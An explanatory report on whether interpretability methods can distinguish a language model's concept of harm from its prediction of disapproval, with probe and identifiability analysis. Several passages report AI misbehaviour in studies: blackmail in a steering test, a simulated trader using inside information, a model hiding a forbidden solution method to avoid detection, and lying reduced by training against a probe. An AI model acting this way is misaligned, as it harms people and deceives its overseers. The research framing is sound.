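# Can interpretability tools separate "this causes harm" from "this would be disapproved of" inside language models?

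## Two ideas that usually appear together in text

Interpretability research studies which quantities a neural network computes between input and output, and how it uses them. In much of the work on language models (programs such as GPT or Claude, which learn by predicting text), researchers search the network's internal numbers for traces of a concept that people can name. Harm is a popular target because developers want to know whether a model has detected a dangerous request or a cruel plan before it acts.

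The idea of harm is also hard to isolate, because people who write about a stabbing or a poisoned well nearly always indicate nearby that it was wrong. In the text a model learns from, "this causes harm" and "people would disapprove of this" therefore appear together far more often than apart. If a researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that appears for stabbings and poisonings, it may represent either idea or a blend of the two. Whether the available tools can distinguish them depends on both the models and the tools, and answering that question requires fairly exact definitions.

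### Harm, and disapproval by someone

An act or event harms someone if it makes them worse off, whether or not anyone knows or minds. This follows the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned that account into a formula. For each way things might have gone under some default action, the formula takes max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), where U is how well off the person is, and averages over those possibilities given what did happen.

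Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so survival statistics can't distinguish the two. But half of the people killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, compared with zero for the first. This calculation uses the patient's own interest in living, not anyone else's opinion. Philosophers dispute the details, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) bases its definition on causation and a default level of utility, but the rival accounts differ mostly on contrived cases.

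Predicted disapproval is the model's estimate that a specified person or group would judge an act negatively. The person or group must be specified because people disapprove of different things. Eating a hamburger at a family lunch would bother almost nobody in Dallas but would upset many families in Gujarat. This report calls the person or group who would disapprove the holder of the disapproval. The holder might be a village, the imagined reader of a news story, or a contractor whom a developer pays to grade a chatbot's answers.

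In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours (such as belching, praying aloud and doing a jigsaw puzzle) with 15 settings (such as a bus, a church and a job interview). They used ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had scored 50 of the resulting scenes for appropriateness from 0 to 9. They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average score that such American respondents would give. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the real averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings were. In a follow-up, GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants.

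So models were already good at predicting disapproval in 2025, at least for American raters and small matters of manners. They still made mistakes, such as GPT-4.5 rating reading in church at 2.73 when the respondents averaged 6.43. A study of the model's internals is concerned with the disapproval the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is correct. The experiment also tested only the model's answers. The information must be somewhere in the network, but a rating task can't show what form it takes or how close it is to the model's concept of harm.

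### Four kinds of passage, and a thousand of them

Once we specify whose disapproval counts, there are four combinations, because an act can be harmful or not and disapproved of or not. The table uses the disapproval of the community around the person who acts, at the time of the act.

| | The community disapproves | The community does not disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is worse off** | A man pushes a stranger down a flight of stairs for fun. | In 1950, parents paint a nursery with lead paint, and the neighbours admire the colour. |
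| **Nobody is worse off** | A man does a jigsaw puzzle in the back pew during a service, disturbing no one, and the congregation would think it disgraceful. | A woman drinks some water in the park. |

The nursery and the jigsaw puzzle are conflict cases, in which one property is present and the other absent. The jigsaw is complicated by a dispute among psychologists over whether people ever fully believe that a wrong is harmless. The nursery also shows why the holder has to be explicit, since changing the holder can move an act between columns but never between rows. If a present-day paediatrician replaces the 1950 neighbours, the case moves to the left-hand column but stays in the same row, because the lead in the children's blood is unchanged.

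Real text is spread very unevenly across the four cells. The running example here is an invented collection of 1,000 passages, each describing one act, with the same holder throughout. In 475 passages the act is harmful and the holder disapproves, in 25 the act is harmful but the holder doesn't disapprove, in 25 the holder disapproves of a harmless act, and in 475 there is neither harm nor disapproval. Each property is present in half of the passages, so the covariance is 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, each variance is 0.25, and the correlation is 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9. Someone who knew only whether a passage involved harm could guess whether the holder disapproved and be right 95% of the time. Only the other 50 passages, the conflict cases, provide evidence that could correct such a guess.

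### Hidden states and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Anything the model has computed about the text and will use later must pass through these vectors.

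Many researchers think that models often represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, so that a state further along a direction has more of the concept. *HARC* (2026), a paper on protecting models from jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), uses two such directions, one for the harmfulness of a request and one for the model's refusal to comply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between them (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) peaks around layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28.

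The running example has a simpler geometry. Suppose that the hidden state at the end of each passage is

x = c + H·u + D·v + noise,

where c is a constant vector, H is 1 if the act is harmful and 0 if not, D is 1 if the model predicts disapproval and 0 if not, and u and v are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Suppose too that the model's predictions about the holder are all correct. The four kinds of passage then cluster at the corners of a square, with 950 passages at two opposite corners and 25 at each of the others. Real hidden states are surely messier, but here at least the right answer is known in advance.

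A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. The researcher labels a set of passages as harmful or harmless, records the model's hidden state x for each, and fits a weight vector w and a threshold so that w·x is above the threshold for harmful passages and below it for harmless ones. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on passages that were not used for fitting. Because w is a vector in the space of hidden states, researchers often use it as an estimate of the concept's direction.

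Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. It is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately and is penalised for using many entries at once. Each dictionary vector, together with its activation on each input, is an SAE feature. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

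Concept erasure changes hidden states so that a chosen class of classifiers, usually linear ones, can no longer predict a concept. In one early method, researchers train a probe to predict the concept, remove each hidden state's component along the probe's weight vector w, and repeat with a fresh probe until no probe does better than guessing. They can then run the model on the altered states, and any change in its output is a clue to how it used the erased information.

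### Encoding, isolation and use

A result from any of these tools might answer one of three questions, which researchers and readers easily confuse. The first is whether the model encodes harm and predicted disapproval separately, so that its hidden states differ between a conflict case and an ordinary one in a way that shows which property is present. The second is whether a given probe, feature or erasure isolates one property and leaves the other unaffected. The third is which property the model uses when it refuses, warns or goes ahead.

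An answer to one does not settle the rest. In the running example the model encodes both, by stipulation, as u and v. That leaves open where a probe trained on the thousand passages would point, and whether u, v or neither has any influence on a refusal. Jailbreaks give a practical case of encoding coming apart from use. *HARC* starts from the hypothesis that a model may go on recognising harm while it writes its answer, even after a jailbreak has defeated the refusal. (Refusal is something the model does, and disapproval is something it forecasts in others, so a gap between harmfulness and refusal is not yet a gap between harm and disapproval.)

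### What a model trained on feedback might learn

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text. In post-training, people, or other models standing in for them, rate its answers, and developers adjust it to favour answers that score well. The ratings record approval and disapproval, but developers hope the model learns something better than how to predict them.

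John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is an early and unusually explicit account of how that hope might come true. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, cautions that predictive power alone does not give a usable concept. A simulation of every molecule in a group of humans could predict anything they did, and so in a sense would contain their values, but nobody could point to the part of it that was the values. Image networks trained for prediction nevertheless have a usable concept of a tree, sometimes in a single neuron or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning that it summarises the information about a clump of matter that remains relevant far away. He expects any predictor with limited capacity to use such summaries. He gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a similarly simple embedding of human values.

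He later limited this confidence to the things people care about, such as trees and other humans. He was much less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, since they vary so much between cultures. In another essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that if natural abstraction fails altogether, a faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's internal language would be long, and instilling it would take very high precision.

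The next step uses feedback, and any data about what people want is a proxy for what they value. But a system that already has a simple embedding of values can score well by using it. The model would then be using human values as a proxy for ratings that were meant to be a proxy for those values. MIT's *Representation Learning* describes similar reuse in transfer learning generally, where features learned on one task serve for another. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point towards values but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the rating process. Wentworth conceded that data meeting both conditions may not exist. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20% for this step and about 10% for the whole path.

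Probably the biggest obstacle, which a commenter raised, is that a very good predictor would have a concept of what people *say* they value, besides any concept of what they actually value. More likely it would have several, one for each group whose talk it has learned to predict. Feedback consists of things people say, so these concepts will fit it better, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where his 10 to 20% had come from. He added that if the proxy is what people call ethical on Twitter, a concept related to signalling is probably a closer match than ethics.

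In the running example, suppose the holder is the rater and carelessness flips 10% of the ratings at random. A model that goes by disapproval then matches about 90% of the ratings, and a model that goes by harm matches about 86%. With twenty ratings the difference would be undetectable, since on average only one would be a conflict case. With a hundred thousand it would be unmistakable, and training would favour disapproval. Wentworth's window is the range in between, where the ratings are informative but the four-point difference is not yet detectable. The window narrows as the feedback grows or improves.

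More hopeful writers reply that feedback matters less than this picture assumes. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay from spring 2026, argues that human text contains so many promises, accusations, excuses and justifications that a model cannot learn to predict it without learning how help and harm relate. Post-training then selects among tendencies the model already has. The essay cites Anthropic's finding of "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company traces largely to pre-training; strengthening the one for desperation made the model resort to blackmail more often in a test. Concepts learned from text can evidently affect behaviour, for good as well as ill. Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, also holds that models learn good and bad in pre-training and that later training pushes them towards the good. He cites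 a chatbot playing a stock trader, which traded on inside information under pressure but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a linear lie-detection probe and cut its lying from 25% to 5%, with the probe still working at the end. *Wentworth’s scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* suggests that even partial alignment might be enough if combined with safeguards that do not depend on the model's values.

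Doubters can accept most of this evidence and interpret it differently. Strong instructions moved the trader's misconduct to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, depending on which way they pushed. These instructions changed what the operator would disapprove of, but not the harm the trade did to other people. Behaviour that changes this much with the operator's wishes looks more like sensitivity to disapproval than to harm, though an obedient model with a good concept of harm might do the same. Cosmos Institute raises the objection that modelling a norm is different from being bound by it, as with an actor who can play a saint or a villain. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay granted that any system trained on language will learn "human values" as people use the phrase, but called that usage a mess of contradictions and expected a system that pursued it to produce displays of virtue and little improvement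 in the world. Wentworth's main worry was a system optimised to look as if it were working. Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for its Mythos model records rare cases in which the model reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Cosmos Institute interprets this as ordinary human corner-cutting, but it also makes disapproval less likely without repairing any harm.

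One commenter replying to Wentworth proposed temporarily removing the model's concepts of what people say about values, then training on the feedback, so that the nearest remaining match is the concept of what people actually value. The commenter did not expect this to work, but thought the concepts of what people say might be easier to find than the values themselves. Concept erasure could do roughly that job if it can remove v and leave u in place.

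## What data can and cannot identify

A researcher has to find both directions before removing v and leaving u in place, and some datasets make finding them impossible, however large the datasets are. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would recover it under stated assumptions, up to harmless relabelling and rescaling. For harm and predicted disapproval, identifiability depends largely on whether conflict cases are rare or missing altogether.

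### Correlated and coextensive properties

Two properties are coextensive in a dataset if they are true of exactly the same cases. The standard example in philosophy is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". The phrases differ in meaning, but if they pick out the same animals, you can't tell from a list of those animals which phrase someone used to compile it. If two properties are only correlated, even strongly, some cases have one but not the other.

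Suppose a researcher deletes the 50 conflict cases from the thousand passages of the running example. H and D are now equal in every remaining passage, so the formula for the hidden state shrinks to

x = c + H·(u + v) + noise.

The 950 passages determine the sum s = u + v, but not how it divides into u and v. The data fit equally well whether the model represents only harm along s, only disapproval along s, or, as is actually the case, both, along the separate directions u and v. Any blend of harm and disapproval along s fits equally well too, because αH + (1 − α)D equals H on every passage for any α. The harm and disapproval labels are identical, so a researcher who trains one probe on each set gets the same probe twice.

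Even if the researcher knows that u and v have length one and are at right angles, the data don't fully identify them. The vectors s/2 + t and s/2 − t are possible values of u and v for every vector t that is perpendicular to s and has length 1/√2. In a plane there are only two such vectors t, and they give the right pair of directions without showing which is u and which is v. In a space of several thousand dimensions there are infinitely many. More passages from the same two cells would not narrow the choice.

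If the dataset again includes some harmful passages that nobody disapproves of, their average hidden state minus the average for passages with neither property is u plus some noise, and v is then s − u. So one kind of conflict case is enough in principle, as long as the effects of the two properties add up. If condemned harm has an effect beyond that sum, both kinds are necessary. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point in a footnote, saying that a method can't be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without assumptions, but that a couple of examples where they don't covary are enough in theory. When the properties come in degrees, a dataset doesn't have to cover every combination. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if the contributions of two concepts add linearly, two combinations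 per value are enough to classify all the rest. For ten grades of harm and ten of disapproval, that is 20 combinations out of 100.

### What rare conflict cases cost

"Enough in theory" can still be expensive. Suppose the researcher regresses each coordinate of the hidden state on the labels H and D by ordinary least squares. The coefficient for harm depends only on the part of H that D doesn't linearly predict, and when D predicts nearly all of H there is little left to work with. The variance of the estimate is

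σ² / (n · Var(H) · (1 − ρ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of passages and ρ is the correlation between the labels. Statisticians call the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor. It compares the variance with what it would have been had the labels been uncorrelated.

| Correlation ρ | Conflict cases per 1,000 passages | Variance inflation | Passages that match 1,000 uncorrelated ones | Conflict cases among them |
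|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 | 5,263 | 263 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 50,251 | 251 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | no number | none |

The last column is the most useful for planning. At high correlations, the researcher needs about 250 conflict cases for this level of precision, and needs tens of thousands of ordinary passages only because the conflict cases are scattered among them. A researcher who can write conflict cases directly avoids collecting most of those passages.

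At ρ = 0.9, the standard error on u − v is 4.4 times the standard error on u + v. A researcher can therefore estimate the blended direction precisely, and get nearly the same result from each sample, but still not know well how it divides between harm and disapproval.

All of this assumes correct labels. Suppose annotators get the disapproval label wrong in a random 2% of passages. At ρ = 0.9, these errors make about 19 ordinary passages per thousand look like conflict cases, alongside 49 real ones. The regression then attributes part of disapproval's effect to harm, and its estimate of the harm direction converges to about u + 0.28v. At ρ = 0.99, where false conflict cases outnumber real ones by four to one, it converges to about u + 0.80v. Adding more passages won't correct this bias. Unless the researcher knows the error rate and corrects for it, carefully labelling a few hundred conflict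 cases would probably help more than collecting a much larger set with casual labels.

### When the training objective rewards mixing

Even with plenty of conflict cases, a learning method may blend two correlated properties because doing so helps meet its training objective. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, using variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a handful of numbers, called latents, and regenerate the image from them. In their example, a network trained mostly on tall people with big feet and short people with small feet may learn a single "size" latent instead of separate latents for height and foot length, even though people can easily imagine a tall person with tiny feet.

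A standard VAE assumes that its latents are independent. If one latent were height and the other foot length, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often, and would fit the data worse. Proposition 1 of the paper formalizes this under three assumptions: the true factors are correlated, the latents are independent under a fixed prior, and a smooth, smoothly invertible map carries the distribution of the factors into that prior. The model can then match the data distribution if and only if the latents are entangled, meaning that they do not correspond one to one with the factors.

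Two normally distributed factors a and b, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, illustrate the entangled solution. Setting the latents equal to a and b would give them a correlation of 0.9, which is inconsistent with the prior. But (a + b)/√3.8 and (a − b)/√0.2 are independent, each with variance 1, and together they determine a and b exactly. The first is overall size and the second is disproportion. The data include all the conflict cases, but this is not the solution a person would have chosen.

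To see how far this happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on pictures of simple objects in which only one pair of factors was correlated. Of these models, 2,880 were VAEs of six types, trained without supervision. They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latents. For object size and viewing angle in one dataset, the score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller in the two other datasets with published scores. In one of them, the correlated pair scored 0.20 under the strongest correlation, against a median of 0.16 for the other pairs.

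A small number of labels removed much of the entanglement. With 100 labelled images, under 0.02% of the dataset, a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the true factors cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. Ten thousand labels reduced the 0.38 only to 0.15, so some entanglement remained. The other method used pairs of images that differed in one factor, without telling the network which one. Models trained this way often separated the factors perfectly, regardless of the correlation's strength, even though the pairs preserved the correlation and the correlated factors therefore typically changed very little.

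Labels for one property may not be enough, however. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) split disentanglement into two requirements. For harm, consistency means that harm stays fixed as long as the harm latent does, even if other latents change. Restrictiveness means that changing only the harm latent changes nothing but harm. They proved that labels for a factor, or pairs of examples that share its value, guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Labeling only harm therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the harm latent will leave disapproval unchanged. Supervising the remaining factors as well does guarantee this, provided that one can get from any case in the data to any other by changing one factor at a time, which is impossible when both conflict cells are empty. Yet in 864 trained models, the two requirements tended to hold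 or fail together. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inductive biases, since their theory doesn't predict it, and suspect that it has led other researchers to think labels on one factor were enough.

Proposition 1 itself does not apply to language models, because a GPT-style model is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that objective requires the coordinates of its hidden states to be independent. Next-token prediction also favors keeping harm and disapproval apart in a way that a VAE's objective does not, since what comes next in a story about a poisoned well depends on whether the villagers have found out. "Entangled" means only that the axes of the latent space don't line up with the factors, while interpretability researchers usually accept any direction. In the Gaussian example the latents are entangled, yet a linear probe could read off either factor perfectly,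 so by the standards of this report that network encodes the two separately. The factors in the images were also known, and most had a natural ordering, whereas harm and disapproval have neither ground-truth labels nor an agreed scale.

The lesson about tools may carry over better than the lesson about models. A researcher who trains a second network to rewrite a language model's hidden states chooses that network's training objective, which can reward mixing concepts together for reasons unrelated to the language model.

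### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies learning from pairs to language models. Its sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) works on the difference between the hidden states of two texts. Nobody has to label the texts or know which concepts changed between them.

The method assumes that the hidden state is a linear function of the concepts, z = A·c, where c lists the concepts' values and each column of A is one concept's direction. Subtracting one text's hidden state from the other's gives δz = A·δc, so everything the texts have in common cancels. An encoder estimates the changes in the concepts from each difference, and a decoder reconstructs the difference from those estimates. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number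 of nonzero changes.

Accurate reconstruction alone recovers the concepts only up to an invertible linear mix, so each learned vector might still change every concept at once. The budget is meant to exclude such mixes, because a mixed description of a change usually needs more nonzero entries than the true one. For every concept that varies, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes must also have a continuous distribution, rather than being concentrated on a few values. Joshi and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold, the concept directions are linearly independent and the budget is set correctly, then the decoder's columns are the true concept directions, up to order and scale. The proof allows the concepts to be statistically dependent.

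When only harm and disapproval vary, the first part of the condition requires some pairs that differ in harm but not in disapproval, and some that differ in disapproval but not in harm. An example of the first kind is two nurseries, both admired by their neighbours, of which only one has lead paint. An example of the second is the man with his jigsaw puzzle in the pew and the same man with it at his kitchen table. If a researcher paired the thousand passages at random, about 45% of the pairs would differ in both properties, 45% in neither, and just under 5% in each property alone. This part of the condition can therefore be met when the correlation is 0.9, but not when the two properties are coextensive.

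The requirement of continuous changes causes more trouble, because harm in the running example is either 0 or 1, and finite sets of values don't meet the requirement. The difference between a random pair of passages needs 1.00 nonzero entries on average when described with the true directions u and v. The average falls to 0.60 with u + v and v, because a pair that differs in both properties then nearly always needs one entry instead of two. This blended solution reconstructs every difference perfectly and stays well within the limit on nonzero entries, so the method could easily return it. In practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise than a count, but the blend is also lower on that measure, at 0.80 compared with 1.00.

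A researcher who chooses the pairs can reverse the result by making the pairs that change only harm and the pairs that change only disapproval each outnumber the pairs that change both. The true directions then need the fewest entries. Grading harm and disapproval on continuous scales would also help, though probably not much if the two grades nearly always moved in proportion.

The experiments score each method by matching every known concept to a learned coordinate and averaging the correlations, so that 1 is perfect. On artificial vectors with ten concepts, up to seven of them changing at once, the SSAE scored 0.993 and an affine baseline 0.769. Those changes came from a continuous distribution, so this is the cleanest test of the theorem. The tests on real hidden states used the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google:

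| Data | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with correlated concepts | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| Truthfulness | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.973 |

The first row is the most striking, but also the least like the problem of separating harm from disapproval. Its pairs are occupation words translated between English and French or between English and German. Each pair changes one of the two contrasts, so the row doesn't test properties that change together nine times out of ten. The advantage also nearly vanished in the much smaller Pythia-70M, where the SSAE scored 0.709 and a publicly available SAE scored 0.697. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is probably the closest of these topics to predicted disapproval.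 On sentences about it, a probe with labels scored far higher than the other methods in both models, and the SSAE scored lowest in Pythia. Scores also depended on how many outputs the encoder had, and nobody knows the right number for ordinary prose. On the word pairs, scores were about 0.99 when the encoder had exactly as many outputs as there were varying concepts, and 0.70 to 0.76 when it had more.

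Mueller and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, tested the method on some 382,000 sentences they generated, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They made positive sentiment and scientific topics go together more and more often, and the SSAE's score stayed steady all the way up to a correlation of 1.0. Presumably the pairs still contained some changes in one concept without the other, since the method can't separate concepts that always change together, which violate its own condition. The researchers then steered the model by setting the feature most associated with a concept to a high value, and measured what happened to the other concepts. They found that a feature can track one concept closely and still change several when used for steering. At a correlation of 0.9 in Gemma, the intended effect was on average only 0.36 times the sum of the side effects.

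### Three places where variation can be missing

So far "the data" has meant whatever the learner is trained on. But an interpretability study has two learners, the language model and the researcher's tool, and conflict cases can be missing from the training data of either one.

Large language models have probably read many cases in which harm and disapproval diverge. If a trillion-word corpus contained one such case per million words, it would contain a million of them, and accident reports, medical histories and etiquette columns supply them steadily. If such cases were missing, the model would have one less reason to keep the two ideas apart, but that wouldn't prove it had merged them. It could learn about harm from medical writing and about disapproval from etiquette columns, then combine them correctly in a case unlike any it had read. An image experiment showed a similar kind of combination.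 Träuble and colleagues gave a trained VAE pictures of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with zero probability in its training data. The network reconstructed them, and their encodings extended the grid formed by the familiar pictures. This result comes from one closely examined model and two simple factors, but it shows that a network can represent a combination it never saw in training.

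Variation can also be missing from the activations. A model may have read many conflict cases and still produce hidden states, at a given layer and token, that don't reflect the difference between harm and disapproval. In the running example, u and v might be the same vector, in which case no labelling scheme or tool could recover two directions at that point in the network. Researchers can test for this by running conflict cases through the model and checking whether any classifier can tell harm without disapproval from disapproval without harm. If none can, that is evidence only about the layers, tokens and classifiers tried, because the information might be elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe misses.

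The third place a gap can occur is the researcher's own dataset, where it is both more likely and easier to fix. A researcher who collects a few hundred vicious acts and a few hundred harmless ones may have no conflict cases, and a probe trained on them will then be unable to separate harm from disapproval even if the model separates them perfectly. A gap in the model's training text does not imply a gap in the researcher's dataset, because the researcher can write passages unlike anything in the training text and record the hidden states they produce.

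Researchers can also fill the gap by mixing sources. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that comparing two classes of observations can separate the concepts unique to either class from the rest, given enough diversity between the classes. Accident investigations describe much harm with little condemnation, while etiquette columns condemn behavior that causes little harm. But the two genres also differ in vocabulary, length and tone, and if the collection contained only these two, genre would coincide almost completely with the property the researcher wants to isolate.

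### When one property causes the other

Harm often causes disapproval. People disapprove of poisoning a well, for example, because it makes others ill. This causal link does not by itself prevent identification, provided that disapproval also has other causes. It does, since disapproval also depends on what people know, whom they care about and which customs they grew up with, and each of these can change while the harm stays the same. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove that factors can be identified without labels, statistical independence or causal assumptions. Their proof requires that every combination of values can occur and that the factors affect the data in perpendicular directions. The running example assumes such directions, but whether real models have them is an open empirical question.

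The causal tie between harm and disapproval makes it harder to write pairs of passages that differ only in harm. Changing only disapproval is easy, because the writer can swap the holder, for example by setting the same hamburger lunch in Dallas and then in Gujarat. To change only harm, the writer must add an injury to which the holder does not react, and the obvious way to do that is to keep the holder ignorant of it, as with the lead paint. If every such passage relies on ignorance, the harms that nobody disapproves of in the passages are exactly the harms that nobody knows about, and the data cannot show which of the two properties a tool has detected.

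Disapproval can also cause harm: people can lose friends and jobs, or be left ashamed. If the congregation sees the man with his jigsaw puzzle and shuns him, he is worse off than if he had left it at home, so on the counterfactual account the act has harmed him. If the sight of it upsets them, it has harmed them too. The puzzle therefore belongs in the harmless row only if nobody notices it. Predicted disapproval can still be high when the people in question never hear of the act. In a passage meant to show disapproval without harm, the disapproval should therefore be hypothetical, or at least have no consequences for anyone in the story.

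### When the concepts overlap in meaning

The problem is harder when there is no settled fact about where one concept ends and the other begins. Simon and colleagues give a mild example, a ball on a field. Its position can be described by two distances, x and y, or by an angle and a distance from the centre. Both descriptions are complete, and without further assumptions the data give no reason to prefer either. Simon and colleagues propose preferring descriptions in which every combination of values can in principle occur.

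By that standard, harm and disapproval are a good choice. A rival description might use the total H + D, as a measure of how bad the act is overall, and the difference H − D. But when the total is 2, the difference must be 0, and only four of the nine conceivable combinations of total and difference can occur, whereas all four combinations of harm and disapproval can. This gives people a reason to describe acts in terms of harm and disapproval, but it doesn't show that a language model does so. The model might have one direction for overall badness and a weaker one for whether the victims and the critics agree, and a probe could still read both harm and disapproval by combining the two directions.

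Moral words such as "cruel", "abusive" and "murder" both describe a harm and condemn it. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts. Data labels can also mix description with condemnation. If annotators mark a request as harmful whenever it breaks a company's content policy, the label records the disapproval of whoever wrote the policy. Any later comparison of "harm" with "disapproval" is then partly a comparison of disapproval with itself.

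Hate speech is a well-studied example of a contested boundary. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses it as the hardest of three comparisons for language models, after computer science versus Shakespeare, which is the easiest, and information security versus the theory of computation, which specialists can tell apart. Even trained annotators disagree systematically about hate speech. With ten times as many annotations, researchers could measure that disagreement more precisely but not resolve it, because some annotators may be thinking of injury to the target and others of what decent people don't say.

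A researcher can fix what the labels mean by adopting the counterfactual account of harm and specifying whose disapproval counts, but this doesn't determine which concepts the model uses. The model learned its concepts from people who say "cruel" far more often than "worse off, whoever minds", so it may most strongly represent the thick concept, which combines harm with disapproval. A probe trained on the researcher's labels could then find a combination of the model's concepts that matches the definition of harm, even if no single concept does.

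## What linear probes find when the labels are correlated

A probe trained on harm labels finds whatever combination of the model's concepts best predicts those labels. The running example is simple enough that we can calculate that combination exactly.

### A harm probe on the thousand passages

The simplest probe is the difference in means. The researcher averages the hidden states of the harmful passages, subtracts the average for the harmless ones, and uses the result as the weight vector w. The holder disapproves of 475 of the 500 harmful passages, so their average is c + u + 0.95v. The average for the harmless passages is c + 0.05v, so w = u + 0.9v, and its cosine with u is 1/√1.81, or 0.74. A probe for disapproval, built the same way, points along 0.9u + v. The cosine between the two probes is 0.99, although u and v are at right angles.

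If we ignore the constant and the noise, the harm probe scores a condemned harm 1.9 and an innocent act 0. It scores the nursery with lead paint, which is harmful but not disapproved of, 1.0, and the jigsaw puzzle in the pew, which is harmless but disapproved of, 0.9. A threshold halfway between the class averages falls at 0.95. The probe therefore classifies both conflict cases correctly, but each score is only 0.05 from the threshold, so a little noise can change the classification.

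*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how Llama-2 models represent true and false statements, describes a standard correction. It replaces the difference in means with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class averages and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states around the average of their own class. This reduces the weight on directions in which members of the same class differ a lot. Harmful passages differ among themselves in disapproval, which adds 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the variance along v. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the corrected probe points along

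u + 0.9 · σ²/(σ² + 0.0475) · v.

At a noise variance of 0.09, the harm probe's weight on v is 0.59 and its cosine with u is 0.86. At 0.01, the weight is 0.16 and the cosine is 0.99. The probe relies more on the disapproval coordinate when the harm coordinate is noisier, because the two usually agree and a second measurement improves accuracy.

The table gives the expected accuracy on harm labels at a noise variance of 0.09, with each threshold halfway between the class averages.

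| Probe direction | Cosine with u | All passages | Conflict cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, u + 0.9v | 0.74 | 96.9% | 55% |
| Corrected, u + 0.59v | 0.86 | 97.5% | 72% |
| Harm alone, u | 1.00 | 95.2% | 95% |
| Disapproval alone, v | 0.00 | 90.7% | 5% |

The probe that isolates harm is less accurate on the full dataset than either probe that mixes harm with disapproval, so a researcher who chose between them by accuracy would reject it. The disapproval direction gets 91% of the harm labels right, even though it carries information about harm only through the correlation between the two labels.

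If the researcher instead collects 250 passages of each of the four kinds, disapproval is equally common among harmful and harmless passages, so it cancels out of the difference. The probe is then exactly u, with or without the correction and at any noise level.

The correction does not always help. *The Geometry of Truth* considers a case in which a second feature varies independently of truth but has a direction that overlaps with truth's. In that case, the difference in means finds the right direction, while logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds one tilted away from it. With unlimited data and equal spread in both classes, logistic regression gives the same direction as the correction. In the running example, the labels are correlated but the directions don't overlap, and the correction brings the probe closer to u. A researcher working on a real model may face correlated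 labels and overlapping directions at once.

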